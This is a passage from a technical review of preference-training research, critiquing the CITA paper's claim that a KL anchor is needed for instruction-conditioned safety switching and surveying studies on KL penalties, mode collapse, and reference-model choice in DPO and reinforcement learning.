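| 0.001 | 0.29 | 5.5 |

Taken alone, the table seems to strongly support their claim. The score of 0.22 without an anchor is about what models get when given no instruction, so the unanchored model seems to have nearly stopped switching.

With λ = 0, however, CITA's loss is just the DPO loss. That run is therefore a second stage of DPO, starting from a model that already scored 0.389 with no explicit anchor. If both numbers are right, the second stage ruined the model's switching, and the best anchor prevented most of the damage but left the score slightly below 0.389. Stopping after the first stage would have worked slightly better and used less compute. The ablation could still show that an anchor helps during prolonged training, but not that switching requires one.

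The explanation for the effect doesn't match the table either. Wanaskar and colleagues argue that without the anchor, reward margins grow out of control and one behaviour overwrites the others. But the run without an anchor has the smallest margin, and the margin nearly doubles at the best λ. A penalty that held the policy near its reference would normally limit the margin. The coded anchor doesn't pull the policy towards the reference, and its push is very weak at these values of λ, so a rise from 0.22 to 0.37 is surprising. It may reflect an unstable run, a detail of the code that the published formula leaves out, or a side effect of making all the dataset's answers less probable. The table has one score per setting and no measure of how much repeated runs vary.

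The paper's accounts of these experiments also disagree with one another:

- The ablation gives λ = 0.0005 an ECLIPTICA score of 0.34 and a margin of 6.8. In the FAQ, the same λ has the scores of the best run, 0.37 and 7.5.
- The FAQ puts the loss from removing the anchor at 20–30%. A fall from 0.37 to 0.22 is 41%.
- In a separate ablation of β, the margin keeps rising to 9.2 at β = 0.20, with 92% of pairs in the right order. The description of the hyperparameter search has the margin peaking at a β of 0.10 to 0.12, and accuracy never rising above about 89%.
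- The training curves for DPO level off at a margin of about 6.0, but a table comparing the two methods gives 2.5 to 3.5 as typical for DPO.
- The main text describes CITA as including a supervised loss. The appendix explains that the researchers removed it because it cut the margin from 2.95 to 0.10 and accuracy from 83% to 51%.

Some of these may be slips in writing up. Together they make it hard to know which runs the ablation compares.

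In the β ablation, as β rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the margin grows from 7.5 to 9.2 but the ECLIPTICA score falls from 0.37 to 0.31. A larger margin on the training preferences evidently doesn't mean better switching. This weakens another of the paper's arguments, that CITA's margin of 7.5 gives it more "headroom" to switch than DPO's 6.0.

Those two margins aren't comparable because they measure change from different reference models. DPO's margin of 6.0, at β = 0.1, means that training raised the log-odds of the chosen answer by an average of 60 from the supervised model. CITA's margin of 7.5, at β = 0.107, means a further increase of about 70 from the DPO model. CITA is meant to keep the policy from moving far, but if both averages cover similar pairs, it ended up more than twice as far from the supervised model as DPO did by this measure.

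### Other explanations for CITA's gains

CITA had more training than the methods it was compared with. DPO made one pass over the preference data, while CITA made a second pass starting from the DPO model. Either the extra training or the new reference model could have raised CITA's scores, even without the anchor. In the FAQ, Wanaskar and colleagues defend the long pipeline by reporting that CITA's ECLIPTICA score is 40% lower when they train it directly on the pretrained model. This shows that CITA benefits from the earlier stages, but only the λ = 0 run hints at how DPO would perform with a second stage.

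CITA also seems to have been tuned more carefully. The researchers chose its settings with Optuna, a hyperparameter search program, over 13 trials by one account and 15 for each version by another. Their comparison table lists DPO's tuning as manual, though they write elsewhere that they ran 13 trials for each family of methods. The search optimised the margin, accuracy and validation loss. But the researchers also compared the trials' ECLIPTICA scores and note that the chosen trial had the best, so CITA's score on that benchmark may be slightly optimistic.

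Wanaskar and colleagues subtract the NoInstruct scores and treat the difference as the effect of training with instructions, but the two models also received different inputs in the test. Only the Instruct model received the benchmark's instruction, so it could score higher because it had an instruction to follow, even if training with system prompts had no effect. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the test instruction requires giving both models the same instruction.

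An FAQ answer gives ECLIPTICA scores that may come from an instruction-switching test: 0.12 for prompting without examples, 0.18 for prompting with a few examples, 0.25 for "DPO + prompting" and 0.37 for CITA. The answer doesn't explain the setup, and the scores are hard to reconcile with the main results, where even models with no instruction scored above 0.2. It also leaves out the Instruct version of DPO, which scored 0.389.

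The supervised models would be another useful baseline. The researchers trained Instruct and NoInstruct versions of them but left both out of the main score charts. If the supervised Instruct model already scored about 0.38 on ECLIPTICA, preference training would have contributed almost nothing to switching.

The comparison of PPO with GRPO is weak evidence against the claim that an explicit KL penalty makes the difference. PPO had a KL penalty, with an initial weight of 0.1, while this version of GRPO had neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, yet GRPO gained more from instructions on all five benchmarks. The evidence is weak because the two methods also used different rewards. PPO's reward model scored answers to the request, while GRPO used simple rules that rewarded refusals of harmful requests, substantial answers and good formatting. As the paper describes them, neither reward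 depended on the alignment instruction, so both methods are poor tests of instruction-conditioned training.

The source of the Conditional Safety prompts is also uncertain. Wanaskar and colleagues describe the test as based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but their dataset link appears to lead to PKU-SafeRLHF, which they used for training. If the test includes requests from the training set, its results are weaker evidence of behaviour on new requests.

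Finally, the whole experiment uses one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset, in English. The researchers list this among their limitations.

### How the researchers answer objections

In the FAQ, Wanaskar and colleagues respond to DPO's lead on ECLIPTICA by saying that the benchmark measures how much behaviour changes, not how well the model is aligned, and that CITA gives up some of this change for consistency. This is partly convincing for Shift, but the Fidelity factor is meant to reward changes in the right direction. They also use the ECLIPTICA score to measure switching in the λ ablation. If a lower score can reflect healthy restraint, the unanchored model's 0.22 is weaker evidence of collapse.

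Their point about bias is stronger. DPO came first, which would be unlikely on a benchmark designed to favour CITA, and they have published the dataset so that others can examine it.

The CITA paper responds to the objection that CITA may have learned only to react to certain phrases by giving rough success rates: about 90% for paraphrases of trained instructions, 75% for combinations, 60% for similar new types and 30% for entirely new ones. These figures suggest some generalisation, but the response doesn't include the number of tests or DPO's rates for comparison. It is also unclear which instructions count as trained, because the training prompts only named types of harm.

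In its boldest reply, Pragya Lab attributes CITA's entire 30.6-point lead over DPO to the separate KL term. The experiment can't support this, because CITA also had an extra stage of training and a different reference model, and the size of the lead depends on how the lab scaled the scores. In its follow-up plan, the lab is more cautious. It lists interference between behaviours inside the model as a limitation that CITA did not solve, and describes the KL penalty as only a partial remedy.

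### What a decisive test would need

All of these results come from the version of the paper that Wanaskar and colleagues posted on 6 January 2026. They also released their code, the benchmark and the supervised, DPO and CITA models, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run several checks without training anything:

- Give the NoInstruct models the test instructions, to see how much switching needs no instructions in training.
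- Score both supervised models, to see how much switching existed before preference training.
- Sample several answers to each prompt, to measure the noise in every score.
- Estimate each model's actual KL divergence from its reference, using the model's own answers, to see whether CITA stayed closer than DPO.

Testing the anchor itself requires new training runs. The data and the anchor should vary separately, which makes four combinations.

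| Preference pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a working KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The safe answer always wins | Does training erase the switching that already exists? | Does the penalty preserve it? |
| Flipped pairs | Are flipped pairs enough? | Does the penalty add anything? |

Every run should start from the same supervised model, use that model as its reference, and train for the same number of steps. Each combination should have the same number of tuning trials, because a badly chosen β or learning rate could make either method look worse. The penalty's gradient must pull the policy back towards the reference, as the term in HyPO does. Further runs with CITA's coded anchor would show whether the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 is repeatable. Running each combination with several random seeds would show whether a difference of 0.02 on ECLIPTICA, or even 9 points on Conditional Safety, is larger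 than the usual variation between runs.

The tests should put the same new requests under opposing instructions, in wordings that the model hasn't seen. They should record the refusal rate under each instruction, not just the absolute gap between the two, and the shares of permissive answers that are harmful or incoherent. They should also sample several answers per request, because a gap of 50 points could mean that the model switches completely on half of the requests or half the time on all of them, a difference that would matter to a deployer. An irrelevant instruction of similar length would show how much of the change comes from having a different system prompt.

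The anchor is mandatory only if ordinary DPO on flipped pairs fails at every reasonable setting and the version with a penalty succeeds. If ordinary DPO switches reliably on those pairs, the claim is false, even if the penalty improves the results a little. If the penalty helps only when the safe answer always wins, it has the narrower use of protecting behaviour that the preference data do not cover. This could be tested by repeating the runs from a chat model that already follows opposing instructions and from one that ignores them. The penalty should protect switching in the first model and slow its development in the second.

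## Can a KL penalty itself cause collapse?

If a developer replaced CITA's coded anchor with a KL penalty that has the correct gradient, the penalty would pull the policy towards its reference, but the policy could still lose most of its variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best policy under a KL penalty often concentrates on a few answers, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. If so, a model may lose variety because its training reached the optimum.

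### How the odds of two answers change

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels the normalising constant Z(x):

π_r(y₁ | x) / π_r(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β).

Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of the second. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

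If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference model for any β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics training, where every correct solution earns 1.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two answers equally probable. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two groups of good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in log-probability gives the β at which the groups are equally probable, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As the formula predicts, the trained policy gave the first group more probability at β = 0.15 and the second group more at β = 0.10. Both groups are common only when β is close to 0.132. At β = 0.01, the second would be about ten billion times as probable as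 the first.

In most of these cases the reward causes the concentration, and the penalty is too weak to prevent it. The exception is when two answers receive the same reward. Without a penalty, any split of probability between them is optimal, including an even one. The penalty makes the reference model's split the only optimal one, however lopsided it is.

### Training a model to say 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. They trained the model with several KL weights and random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was more probable under the original model.

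The odds formula explains only part of this result. Since the rewards were equal, the best policy should have kept the original odds between 1 and 2. It should not have dropped one number altogether, and no run should have settled on 2. Something in the training process must have widened the gap.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards of good answers to cancel the reference's preferences. It takes every answer with a reward above some threshold and finds the one that is most probable under the reference, z. Each good answer y then gets the reward

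r(x, z) + β log [π_ref(z | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

With β = 0.1, a good answer that is 15 times less likely than z gets a bonus of 0.27. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the best policy gives every good answer the same probability as z. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

The gains were smaller on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and scored its answers with a reward model they hadn't used in training. They also counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each question.

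| Training | Reward on test questions | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar method) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the rewards and 0.25 for the counts, so GRPO and RLOO caused no clear loss of distinct answers here. A measure based on embeddings fell from 0.22 to about 0.19, but it fell with MARA too. In a third test on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but broader measures of molecular diversity barely changed.

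### What the direction of the divergence changes

Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". This is true when one bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so minimising either divergence could fit them.

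With a forward penalty in place of the usual reverse one, the best policy is

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so changing the direction doesn't help with that problem.

The KL penalty has a large effect when the rewards are unequal. Suppose the reference refuses half the time, and refusing earns 1 while helping earns 0.

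| β | Helps, reverse penalty | Helps, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | effectively never | 0.5% |

As β shrinks, the probability of the lower-reward answer falls exponentially under the reverse KL penalty, but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward one. GX-Chen and colleagues first wrote that variety depends mainly on factors other than the direction of the KL penalty. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* qualifies this by listing the type of penalty among the factors that jointly determine the best policy.

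*The Choice of Divergence* tested the forward KL penalty as a form of rehearsal. Before training, the researchers collected the original model's correct answers to problems it already solved reliably. During training, the penalty kept those answers probable, which amounts to supervised training on them. The penalty did not apply to harder problems. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on a similar benchmark (Bird), a less similar one (Spider) and mathematics, which was not part of the training.

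| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results, and both preserved more of the 16-attempt score than GRPO did. Forward KL did better on the other tests. On mathematics, the model trained with reverse KL did worse than the one trained with no penalty. This is the best evidence here that a reverse penalty can do harm. However, the forward version also differs in which problems and answers its penalty covers, so direction may not explain the whole gap between the two versions.

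More rehearsal isn't always better. Applying a related divergence to every problem raised the 16-attempt score on Bird to 76.6, above the original model's, but the one-attempt score fell to 57.4, below GRPO's.

### Splitting the penalty into two parts

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss of variety to two jobs that the KL penalty combines. The reverse divergence can be written as

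KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

The first part is the *cross-entropy*, which is low when the policy gives answers that are probable under the reference. H(π) is the *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The penalty therefore favours both closeness to the reference and variety, with the same weight β.

When raters disagree, a small β makes the optimal policy give the majority's answer almost every time. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward advantage of log 4. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the odds that the policy gives the majority's answer are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, even though a fifth of the raters prefer the other.

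Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their alternative, gives the entropy its own weight, α. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α).

With α = 1 and the same even reference, the policy chooses the two answers 80% and 20% of the time, matching the raters. SPL also weakens the reference's preferences among equally good answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, reference odds of 15 to 1 become 1.3 to 1. Like DPO, SPL can train directly on preference pairs:

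L_SPL = −E log σ(α log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_θ(y⁻ | x)] − β log [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

People usually get more varied text from a trained model by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models with DPO and SPL, then compared SPL with DPO at raised temperatures on nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. SPL gave a better trade-off on all nine. High temperatures soon produced nonsense, whereas SPL's text remained mostly readable.

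On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, SPL outperformed standard DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where one good method is enough. SPL's quality also fell when α was very high, which Slocum and colleagues suggest may be due to label noise. In one of their datasets, raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs, and a model that reproduces all of that disagreement also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

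Slocum and colleagues call the KL penalty a cause of lost variety, but their formula supports a narrower conclusion. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would also give the 80/20 split, but it would hold the policy much closer to the reference in every other respect. SPL lets a developer aim for variety without this side effect.

The cross-entropy part can do harm by itself when the reference is very narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that varied only how widely the reference's actions spread around its average action, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance fell or stopped improving. A language model whose reference almost always refuses could have similar difficulty learning to help,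 unless the developer updates the reference.

### Does maximising reward cause the collapse?

The number task left a puzzle, because the runs dropped an answer that the best policy would have kept. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. Let pᵢ be the current probability of outcome i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the policy's average reward. If training maximises the average reward by small steps, then

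d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose two good outcomes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and each earn 1, while a bad one has the remaining 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The log of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. The more common outcome becomes more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward, and the wider gap makes the next update more unequal.

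Sinha and colleagues state that this holds regardless of KL regularisation. That claim is too strong, because their equation describes training on the reward alone, and a KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. Elsewhere they write that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning, which is consistent with the mathematics.

Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, estimated from a group of sampled answers. If six of eight answers reach outcome A and two reach B, and both outcomes earn 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 for A and 4 for B. Training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. If two outcomes earn 1 and 0.5, they occur two thirds and one third of the time.

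The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. Both methods had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

| Share of valid solutions found | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains show that the KL penalty in the GRPO runs preserved little variety. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, it found 17.6% of solutions with groups of four answers, and 25.6% with groups of 32 under the setting that had worked best for groups of 16.

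Its results on drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard algorithm failed to find 100 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues needed only about 1,400 with an algorithm and task of the same names, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

Inverse scaling also needs a way to tell whether two answers count as the same outcome. This is easy for graphs or molecules, but harder for two refusals with different wording. Because the method produces mediocre outcomes in proportion to their reward, harmful answers would need a reward of zero.

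### When the anchor stops pulling

A KL penalty can also fail because its gradient vanishes. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and declining earns 0. A rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose the model answers with probability p, has log-odds v = log[p/(1 − p)] of answering, and started with log-odds v₀. The gradient of the reverse KL divergence with respect to v is

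p(1 − p)(v − v₀).

The reward gradient contains the same factor, p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The gradient of the forward divergence is instead p − p₀, where p₀ is the original probability of answering. The table shows the strength of each pull back towards the original model, which answered 88% of questions.

| Current chance of answering | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
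|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.0011 | 0.88 |

The reverse KL penalty is weakest when the model almost never answers, which is also when the penalty is most needed. This method trains on answers sampled from the policy, so such a model provides almost no answers to learn from.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They tested it on 500 questions that it could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

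In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on those questions. The median stayed at 1.000. Penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had therefore taught the model to decline easy ones too. A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered on most questions.

This is the closest of these experiments to collapse across instructions. Wanaskar and colleagues argue that an anchor should stop training under one instruction from spilling over to another. Here, training on one set of questions spilled over to another, and although the anchor didn't cause the spillover, it failed to stop or reverse it. Che and colleagues state that the result requires the model to be able to decline during training, the questions to share a limited set of weights, and answering everything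 to lose points. Their repair removes the first condition by making the model answer every question and report its confidence, so that developers can filter out doubtful answers later.

DPO on flipped pairs doesn't have the same weakness, because the answers come from the dataset. If the margin on a permissive pair is negative, the gradient raises the helpful answer's log-probability with a weight of at least β/2, however rarely the model would give that answer. The preference term can then restore a behaviour that a reverse KL penalty can't.

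### Fine-tuning on varied answers

Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety without any penalty against a reference model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people's answers match 50% of the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the population's gives 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

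With enough data, fine-tuning four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys brought their median ratios close to 1 on every survey. Three of the models had started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, where the comparison used code similarity, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides.

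This should happen because, by a theorem in the paper, the difference between the two chances of agreement can't exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model), which supervised training reduces. A model close enough to the target must therefore have about the right variety.

The same theorem shows that a KL anchor guarantees only the *reference's* variety. If the reference is a chat model with a ratio of 2.9, a strong anchor would tend to keep the policy too uniform. Fine-tuning avoids this problem, but it needs many real answers from the population the model should match. Developers often use preference training to get answers that are better than typical human ones, rather than to match a population.

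### Replies in defence of the penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a formal argument that a KL penalty prevents collapse. If the reference gives every answer a positive probability, then so does the best policy, because it multiplies each of those probabilities by an exponential, which is never zero. The proof is correct but guarantees very little, since an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ still satisfies it and no user will ever see that answer.

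*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) offers another defence. It studies training without correct answers, where a model earns rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The paper argues that the model can't force agreement by degrading its reasoning without a large KL penalty, because the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning. But the penalty also depends on β. If half of 1,000 reasoning tokens each add 0.1 to the divergence, the total is 50. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.05, far less than a reward of 1.

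The argument from length also doesn't apply when the policy collapses onto one kind of behaviour. Suppose the reference refuses half of the time, and the policy always refuses but keeps the reference's distribution over refusals. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or about 0.693, whether the refusals are ten tokens long or a thousand.

Korbak and colleagues make a stronger case by comparing the penalty with no penalty. Maximising the reward alone leaves only the highest-reward answers, so adding a KL term can only help variety. GX-Chen and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that the improvement may be too small to matter at the values of β that developers use, and their formula supports this.

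The rehearsal defence from Wanaskar and colleagues is weaker because CITA's KL penalty, as written, averages over the new policy's answers rather than the original model's, so it can hardly rehearse a behaviour the policy has stopped showing. Results from Che and colleagues show how weak the penalty's pull is by then.

### Variety and switching are separate

Most of this evidence concerns variety in the answers to a single prompt. How much a model switches between instructions is a different quantity, and the two add up. If I is the instruction and Y the answer, then

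H(Y) = H(Y | I) + MI(Y; I).

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers pooled across instructions, and H(Y | I) is the entropy of the answers under a given instruction, averaged over instructions. The mutual information, MI(Y; I), measures how much the answer depends on the instruction. The table assumes that the strict and permissive instructions are equally common.

| Model | Variety under each instruction | Dependence on instruction | Pooled variety |
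|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed refusal when strict, one fixed helpful answer when permissive | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Refuses or helps at random under both | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100 equally likely refusals when strict, 100 equally likely helpful answers when permissive | 4.605 | 0.693 | 5.298 |

The first two models have the same pooled variety, although only the first switches, so a test that pools their answers can't distinguish them.

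When the reward depends on the instruction, the concentration that GX-Chen and colleagues warn about makes the policy switch reliably between behaviours. Suppose the reference refuses half of the time under both a strict and a permissive instruction, and the behaviour that each instruction calls for earns 0.5 more reward than the other. By the odds formula, a policy with β = 0.1 refuses 99.3% of the time under the strict instruction and 0.7% under the permissive one. Raising β to 1 would preserve more variety, but the refusal rates would be 62% and 38%.

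If the reward ignores the instruction, as in CITA's training data, the formula adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing under both instructions. If the reward for refusing is 1 higher than for helping and β = 0.1, reference log-odds of 2 and −2 become 12 and 8. The difference is still 4, so comparing log-odds would show no loss of switching, although the model now refuses more than 99.9% of the time under both instructions.

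Remedies for lost variety can therefore weaken switching if developers apply them to the wrong choice. If 80% of raters prefer refusal under the strict instruction and 80% prefer help under the permissive one, SPL with α = 1 and an even reference gives a gap of 60 percentage points between the refusal rates, while ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 would give nearly 100. For a safety rule, most deployers would want the larger gap. MARA is easier to reconcile with switching because its threshold can depend on the instruction. It would then equalise the permitted answers and leave the rewards of forbidden ones unchanged.

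## Which reference, and how strong a penalty?

A developer who adds a KL penalty has to choose a reference model, a penalty weight, and the inputs on which to measure drift. The reference matters because the best policy keeps much of the reference's behaviour, including any tendency to ignore instructions.

### Using a stronger model as the reference

DPO normally uses the supervised model as both the starting point and the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried other references. They trained two 7-billion-parameter supervised models, one based on Mistral and one (Tulu 2) based on Llama 2, on about 64,000 preference pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores at the best β for each reference.

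| Reference model | Mistral-based model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The supervised model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family, and Tulu 2 got worse with the Mistral reference. Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training, but two models and two references are too few to establish this. The Mistral-based model also scored just below its reference's own 20.55, so it may mostly have copied the stronger model's preferences.

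They also tried a DPO-trained model as the reference, as CITA does. The supervised Mistral-based model scored 16.75 after training with its own best DPO version as the reference, compared with 16.24 for that DPO version. The gain is small, and this run started from the supervised model, unlike CITA's training.

Removing the reference gave a score of 12.84 and answers more than twice as long as DPO's. The loss then used β times an answer's log-probability as its reward. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally probable, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to ordinary text.

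### Updating the reference during training

TR-DPO (2024) updates the reference during training. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals, while a soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's. After a hard update, every reward margin is zero again and the weight on each pair's gradient in DPO returns to β/2, so pairs that had almost stopped influencing training regain their influence.

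Updating the reference also allows more total drift. In the earlier example, where β = 0.1 and raters agree 90% of the time, DPO's target change in the log-odds is 22. With a hard update after each of three completed rounds, the total change could reach 66.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate was 40.3% with DPO, 42.8% with TR-DPO's hard updates and 43.5% with its soft updates. In the paper's own tests on a smaller model, TR-DPO drifted further from the original reference than DPO.

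Replacing the reference can also carry errors from one round to the next. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of DPO, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. In later rounds, the policy wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them. They reversed some labels at random and measured win rates against the supervised model.

| Share of labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with a merged reference |
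|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

The merged reference is a weighted average of the policies from all earlier rounds, with weights learned from preference data. It gave better results at every noise level in the table. However, the comparison has no run that kept the original reference throughout, so it doesn't show whether replacing the reference caused the decline. Training on newly generated data with wrong labels could also have caused it.

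Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, found the opposite in some small noisy problems, where a moving reference beat a fixed one by 5–11% in three of four scenarios. For simulated robots learning to copy a teacher, the better choice depended on the task. These problems are very different from training chat models, so the results mainly show that neither choice is always better.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

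*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) makes a stronger case for moving the reference. It analyses how quickly reinforcement learning can improve a model that already gives the best answer fairly often. The paper measures the model's *coverage* by the average number of samples needed to get a best answer, so a lower number is better.

Their lower bound applies to REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. The setting is deliberately easy, with one prompt, a separate parameter for each answer, and exact gradients. For any target error ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem in which the original model gives a best answer at least one time in six. To get and stay within ε of the maximum reward, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy whose probability of giving a best answer is exponentially small in 1/√ε, so the number of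 training steps is exponential in 1/√ε. This holds for any KL weight, including zero, and any learning rate up to 0.2.

A small example shows how the best answer can lose probability while the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a nearly-as-good answer earns 0.9 and has 70%, and a bad answer earns 0 and has the remaining 13%. The average reward is 0.80. REINFORCE changes each answer's parameter at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage:

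- best answer: 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034
- nearly-as-good answer: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070
- bad answer: 0.13 × (−0.80) = −0.104.

The second answer is so common that its parameter grows twice as fast as the best answer's. After rescaling, the second answer gains probability and the other two lose it.

A penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this collapse. To allow a reward within ε of the maximum, the penalty's weight has to be roughly ε or smaller. Huang and colleagues show that at that weight, the penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the best answer has become exponentially rare.

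Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. In the example, with a KL weight of 1 and an exact solution each time, one round raises the best answer's probability from 17% to 20%, and 50 rounds raise it to 97%. A single round with the original reference and a weight of 1/50 has the same ideal solution as the 50 rounds, but the resets reach it in short steps that are each easier to learn.

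Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its exact solution, the final reward falls short of the maximum by at most w log(2C)/T, where w is the KL weight, C is the original model's coverage and T is the number of rounds. On most prompts, every intermediate policy also gives a best answer at least half as often as the original model did. With C = 6 and w = 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes about 250 rounds. But each round would have to end within about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats of its exact solution, which is a very strict condition.

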